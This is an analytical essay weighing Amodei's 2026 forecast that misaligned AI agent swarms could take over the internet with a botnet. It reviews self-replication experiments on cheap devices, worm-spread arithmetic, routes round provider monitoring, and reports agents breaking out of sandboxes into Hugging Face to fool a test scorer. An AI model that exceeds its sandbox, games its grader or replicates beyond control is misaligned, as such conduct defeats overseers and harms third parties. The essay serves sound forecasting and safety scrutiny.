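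The scenario *AI 2027* shows how accurate forecasts on one question can make forecasts on another seem more credible. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* describes how the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also reviewed a 2021 essay that tried to predict the world of 2026. Todd reports that AI has progressed 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts, although that estimate comes from Kokotajlo's own organisation. But accurate predictions of revenue and benchmark scores don't test the scenario's ending, in which AI agents are capable of taking control from humanity.

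Still, accuracy about AI's abilities has some bearing on forecasts of harm. When a lack of skill held attackers back, as it often did in writing exploits, anyone who underestimated AI probably underestimated the harm too. A better model changes much less when attackers lack a laboratory or a laundering network, or when few people want to kill.

### Scoring predictions of harm

In this debate, checked predictions of AI-caused harm are much less common than predictions of test scores. Many forecasts from the worried side have no number or date. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, report that AI's boosters and fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions will become "a way of life". Their agreement is some evidence, but they have all read about the same incidents, and no particular number of attacks would prove them wrong. Marcus said in October that an earlier prediction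 of a "perfect storm in cybersecurity" had come true, but the term had no agreed definition, so Marcus could decide when the prediction had been met.

The sceptics' record is no easier to judge. Some sceptics who doubted Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign said that agents could not carry out long tasks without human help, a claim that several later cases make hard to maintain. But that claim was about ability, and few sceptics had said how many serious AI-assisted attacks they expected by a given date, so the absence of a catastrophe does little to support them either.

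The State of AI Report, an annual review, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 and graded 33 of its own predictions as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This 48% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, because correctly predicting a few surprising events can be more impressive than predicting many obvious ones.

The State of AI Report's latest predictions, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), include two about harm or something close to it. One is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete parameters of a closed model. The other is that a US regulator or exchange will blame an abnormal movement in share prices on AI agents that placed similar orders for ordinary investors. The second is easier to grade because it specifies who has to make the finding. Grading the first will require someone to decide whether AI "led" the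 attack, the same kind of question that makes the Binance theft so difficult to classify.

A forecaster could avoid much of this trouble by predicting a total that can be counted without knowing whether AI was involved, such as the number of hospitals that ransomware closes in a year. The forecaster would make two predictions, one assuming that criminals gain a lot from AI and the other that they gain little. If the two predictions were far enough apart, the outcome would count against one side.

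## One warning examined: could AI agents take over the internet?

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive warned that a swarm of more capable but similarly misaligned agents could soon do far more damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This timeframe makes the warning easier to check than the many AI warnings that have no date.

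A botnet is a group of computers or other devices that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. One way to build a botnet is to release a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from each infected machine to others. The "bots" are the hijacked devices, not AI agents. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, confuses the two by describing a botnet as a network of AI bots linked by malware. Botnets are much older than AI agents. In 2016, one called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, and an attack from it made Twitter and other large sites hard to reach for much of a day.

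Amodei did not say where the AI would run. The agents might stay in a data centre and send commands to the hijacked devices, much as criminals do now. Or the hijacked devices might run the model themselves, which would leave no single computer to switch off. Some of the objections apply to only one of these versions.

### Six conditions

For the forecast to come true, at least six conditions would have to hold:

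- The model can run somewhere its developer cannot switch it off.
- The swarm gets enough computing power, by paying for it or stealing it.
- It can break into new devices, including ones with ordinary protection.
- It survives when owners restart, update or clean those devices.
- Companies and police fail to find and disable whatever coordinates it.
- Something sets it off, such as a person who releases it or an agent that starts spreading in pursuit of another goal.

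*RepliBench*, an earlier benchmark from AISI, covered much of this list. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided autonomous replication into obtaining resources, obtaining a model's parameters, copying the model onto other computers and staying there. They tested five leading models, all since replaced by their developers, and judged that none was a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the parts.

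Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it do. The chance that all six hold would then be about 26%. If one of them had only a 10% chance, the combined chance would drop to about 3%. A good objection to one condition can therefore make the forecast much less likely, even if the other five conditions are quite likely.

### Where the AI would run

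Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that the most capable models cannot run outside data centres because they need extremely expensive machines, which Tait calls "functionally supercomputers". Tait sees "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves out and running elsewhere. Johnson contrasts this with a claim by Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, that people could not unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Tait's argument is an equally good objection to any version of Amodei's forecast in which frontier models run on hijacked household devices.

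The size of these models also makes it harder for a swarm to stay hidden. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the expert Watkins says a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would generate a lot of traffic that would look suspicious to anyone monitoring it.

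"Zero chance" still seems too strong, because a model could move from one data centre to another. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full control of a group of the company's own research computers, so it is possible for agents to take over such machines. But there are far fewer data centres than household devices, and data centre owners can cut the power.

If the agents stay where their developer put them, they don't need to copy themselves. The developer can then stop them, but only after noticing what they are doing, which took OpenAI 11 days. Any ordinary malicious software they had already spread would keep running after the agents were stopped, but they could no longer adapt it when defenders responded.

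Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argues in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that a swarm of AI agents would be more expensive to run than an ordinary botnet. A botnet costs its operator very little once the devices are infected, but a swarm also needs models and computing power. Lee calls this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor the activity and cut it off. Using an open-weight model avoids that control, but the attacker still has to pay for computers.

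Attackers have already found ways around some of that control. The activist whom Anthropic caught in 2026 used stolen access keys for a month. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that in a number of cases malicious users switched to open-weight models after Claude's safeguards blocked them. Lee's argument is more convincing for a very large swarm. A few stolen keys can be enough for one hacker, but agents directing millions of devices would run up a bill that somebody would probably notice.

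### What "take over" means

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. The internet consists of many different networks and technologies, so it is hard to picture a single takeover. Dhamani thinks it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne also objects to the leap from AI being able to hack everything to AI being able to control everything.

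A swarm of agents could do enormous damage without controlling the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, says agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Ortutay recalls a partial precedent from 2024, when a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, although no attack was involved.

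Amodei's forecast could therefore be roughly right about the damage but wrong about the takeover. The two also need different defences. A few software providers can check their updates more carefully, but no single organisation can secure millions of badly made household devices.

### Breaking in and staying in

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that Amodei's forecast "is not a credible warning" because Amodei does not explain how the swarm would break into the machines, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. Greg Notch of the security company Expel similarly complained that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they do not have to show the steps.

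That is a fair description of Amodei's essay, which goes from one real incident to a much larger imagined one in a few sentences. But the steps it leaves out may still be possible, and other researchers have tested some of them. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes an experiment with an AI worm that found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases and copied itself after 88% of the successful exploits. The whole sequence therefore succeeded about 37% of the time, though the worm had ready-made tools to help with the copying.

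A worm spreads if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. If each copy tries 10 machines and succeeds on 37% of them, it makes an average of 3.7 new copies and the worm spreads rapidly. If only one real machine in 20 is as weakly protected as those in the experiment, and the rest resist completely, the average falls to 0.185 and the worm dies out. But if each copy survived long enough to try 100 machines, the average would rise to 1.85 and the worm would spread again. Estimates of how fast an AI worm would spread therefore depend heavily on what researchers assume about defences.

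The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator that the research group Palisade built from its own tests, in which agents had to hack weakly defended computers and copy themselves. In the simulation, a version of Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumed an unlimited supply of targets, and in the tests Palisade had told the agents which machines to attack. Palisade called the result an upper limit.

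Persistence is harder to test because it depends on what defenders do over weeks or months. Police and technology companies have broken up many botnets by seizing the servers that control them. They could do the same to a botnet whose AI runs on a few rented servers. Shutting down the botnet would be much harder if each infected device, or each small group of devices, could make its own decisions.

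### What would set it off

Amodei's forecast assumes that future agents will be about as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face. Sceptics question how much that attack shows. Sabin points out that it happened during a hacking test, with the agents' safety filters turned off. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed extremely lax sandboxes.

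Misra's explanation is not very comforting, because training that produces agents willing to attack strangers is dangerous. But the agents' motive makes a lasting botnet less likely. They broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool a test's scorer, and they would have had little use for its servers once the test was over. Agents would need a goal that lasted for months to try to control millions of devices for that long.

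A person could supply that goal. Criminals already rent out botnets, and one could plausibly tell a swarm of agents to keep spreading. That would be misuse rather than the unintended outcome Amodei described, and it would require only a model that followed harmful instructions, not a misaligned one.

### Anthropic's experiments with small models

A month after the essay, two Anthropic researchers published experiments on the version of the threat in which the hijacked devices run the AI themselves. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small open-weight models, rather than frontier models, could run on and spread between cheap internet-connected products such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes.

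They first tested whether a model could set up a working AI model on unfamiliar hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 8 of 9 device types. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, adds that small models improved at the task when they could leave notes for later copies of themselves. Their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

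Another experiment tested whether cheap devices could share the work of running a larger model. Zhou and Freeman split a version of Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, a 300-word answer takes about 17 minutes, and writing 100,000 tokens takes about three days.

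The last experiment was the closest to a worm. Zhou and Freeman set up a closed network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, and started the worm on one of them. It had to find the others, copy itself to each one and set up a working AI model there. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, reached all eight machines in 4 of 5 trials. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), no other open-weight model in the test completed the whole cycle. With only five trials, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 28% and 99%.

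Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. A small improvement on each step could change this. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten in 35% of attempts, but one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes them in 82%. This makes it more plausible that small models could go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within months, as Zhou and Freeman expect.

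Zhou and Freeman acknowledged that their network was easier to break into than a real one. Its imitation devices did not ask for a login, so the researchers called their result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 was also too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Zhou and Freeman as admitting, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

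### Was the test rigged?

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what its headline claimed. He objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the AI programs, that their instructions told them to spread and that the target machines had no login. The Dispute Index reports that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar criticisms. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study more seriously, as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

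Kurtzer's most important objection is the missing login, because breaking in is one of the hardest parts of spreading. The objection about the instructions matters less, because researchers who want to know whether a model can do something have to ask it to, and a criminal would ask too. Kurtzer also denied that the experiments showed any self-replication. This is strictly true of the worm, because the model that did the planning never ran on the machines the worm reached.

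But the title says only that models "may be capable" of replicating, and the article describes the study's limitations. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise reported that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps. The criticism applies better to anyone who read the study as a demonstration of a working AI worm.

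### Which objections the study weakened

The TV boxes show that a fairly capable model can run without a data centre, but they don't contradict Tait, who was talking about Anthropic's most capable models. Nolan reports estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some frontier models. At the experiment's number of parameters per box, a model of that size would need nearly 2,900 boxes, and it would probably run far more slowly than 0.39 tokens per second. In a real botnet, the boxes would also be in different homes, and the connections between them would be slower.

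Even the smaller models are a tight fit. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 GB of memory, the same amount as each TV box. The model took up 768 MB, and a 9-billion-parameter model compressed in the same way would not fit. Saxton's model obeyed its three rules at first but then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. One home experiment proves little about other models, but it suggests that a model small enough to hide on one cheap device may be too unreliable to run a long attack.

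The study is stronger evidence against Lee's argument about cost. A model that runs on hijacked devices needs neither a commercial service nor a rented server, so the attacker avoids both the chokepoint and the cost. But relying on hijacked devices also slows the attack. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days, whereas infections by the Slammer worm of 2003, which used no AI, initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds.

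A slow worm can still infect a very large number of devices if nobody removes it. If the number doubled every three days, it would go from one to a million in 60 days. If defenders cleaned half of the infected devices in each three-day period, the total would stop growing. A bank could easily clean its devices that fast, but the owners of cheap TV boxes may never notice the infection, and some manufacturers never issue a fix.

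Martin's questions remain mostly unanswered. Results from machines without logins reveal little about how a swarm would break into protected ones, and a test on eight machines with no defenders can't show how long a botnet would last. The server that ran GLM-5.2 was also the kind of central point that police could seize. Dhamani's objection also still holds, because even a botnet of millions of TV boxes would be a small part of the internet.

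The largest gap is between the models in the study and those in Amodei's forecast. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face used previously unknown software flaws to escape its sandboxes, and Amodei imagined a more capable one. Models that can do such things are too large to hide on household devices, where only much weaker models fit. The study is therefore much better evidence for a warning about a slow worm in badly protected gadgets than for one about the entire internet. The gap may narrow as small models improve, or if a frontier model in a data centre starts a worm that small models then carry on.

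Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Mirai supports this view, since it was a small, simple program that captured hundreds of thousands of devices. An attacker who wanted to overload websites would gain little by adding several gigabytes of AI. Zhou and Freeman answer that an AI worm, unlike ordinary malicious software, could work out how to infect unfamiliar devices by itself. That could be a real advantage, because one worm could then infect many kinds of product. But they have not compared it with the next best alternative, in which an attacker uses AI to write an ordinary worm for each kind of device. Researchers at Calif have already done something similar, using AI to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything.

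### When the forecasts come due

Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance in their test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. They called this a rough estimate. In early December the deadline was still a few weeks away. For the estimate to hold, a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer would have to complete the whole copying cycle about as reliably as GLM-5.2 did, so good scores on general benchmarks would not be enough. Even then, it would have succeeded only on machines without a login. Zhou and Freeman also predicted that small replicators "may be possible soon after", but they gave no date.

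Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, dates Amodei's essay to 12 September 2026, so the window of 6 to 12 months runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027.

If no botnet has taken over the internet by then, that will not prove Amodei wrong, because the forecast was only that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover. Amodei could say that the ability existed but nothing triggered a takeover, or that companies had followed the essay's advice to slow down. A takeover would support the forecast, but without one, both sides could claim to have been right.

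Researchers could test the ability more directly in a closed network with ordinary logins and a team of defenders who remove infected machines. The swarm would have to run on the computers it captured and keep control of them for several weeks. If the leading models of September 2027 failed this test badly, even after researchers had made a serious attempt to get their best performance, that would be strong evidence against Amodei's forecast. If they succeeded, Martin would have an answer to the questions about breaking in and persisting, but not to the question about law enforcement.
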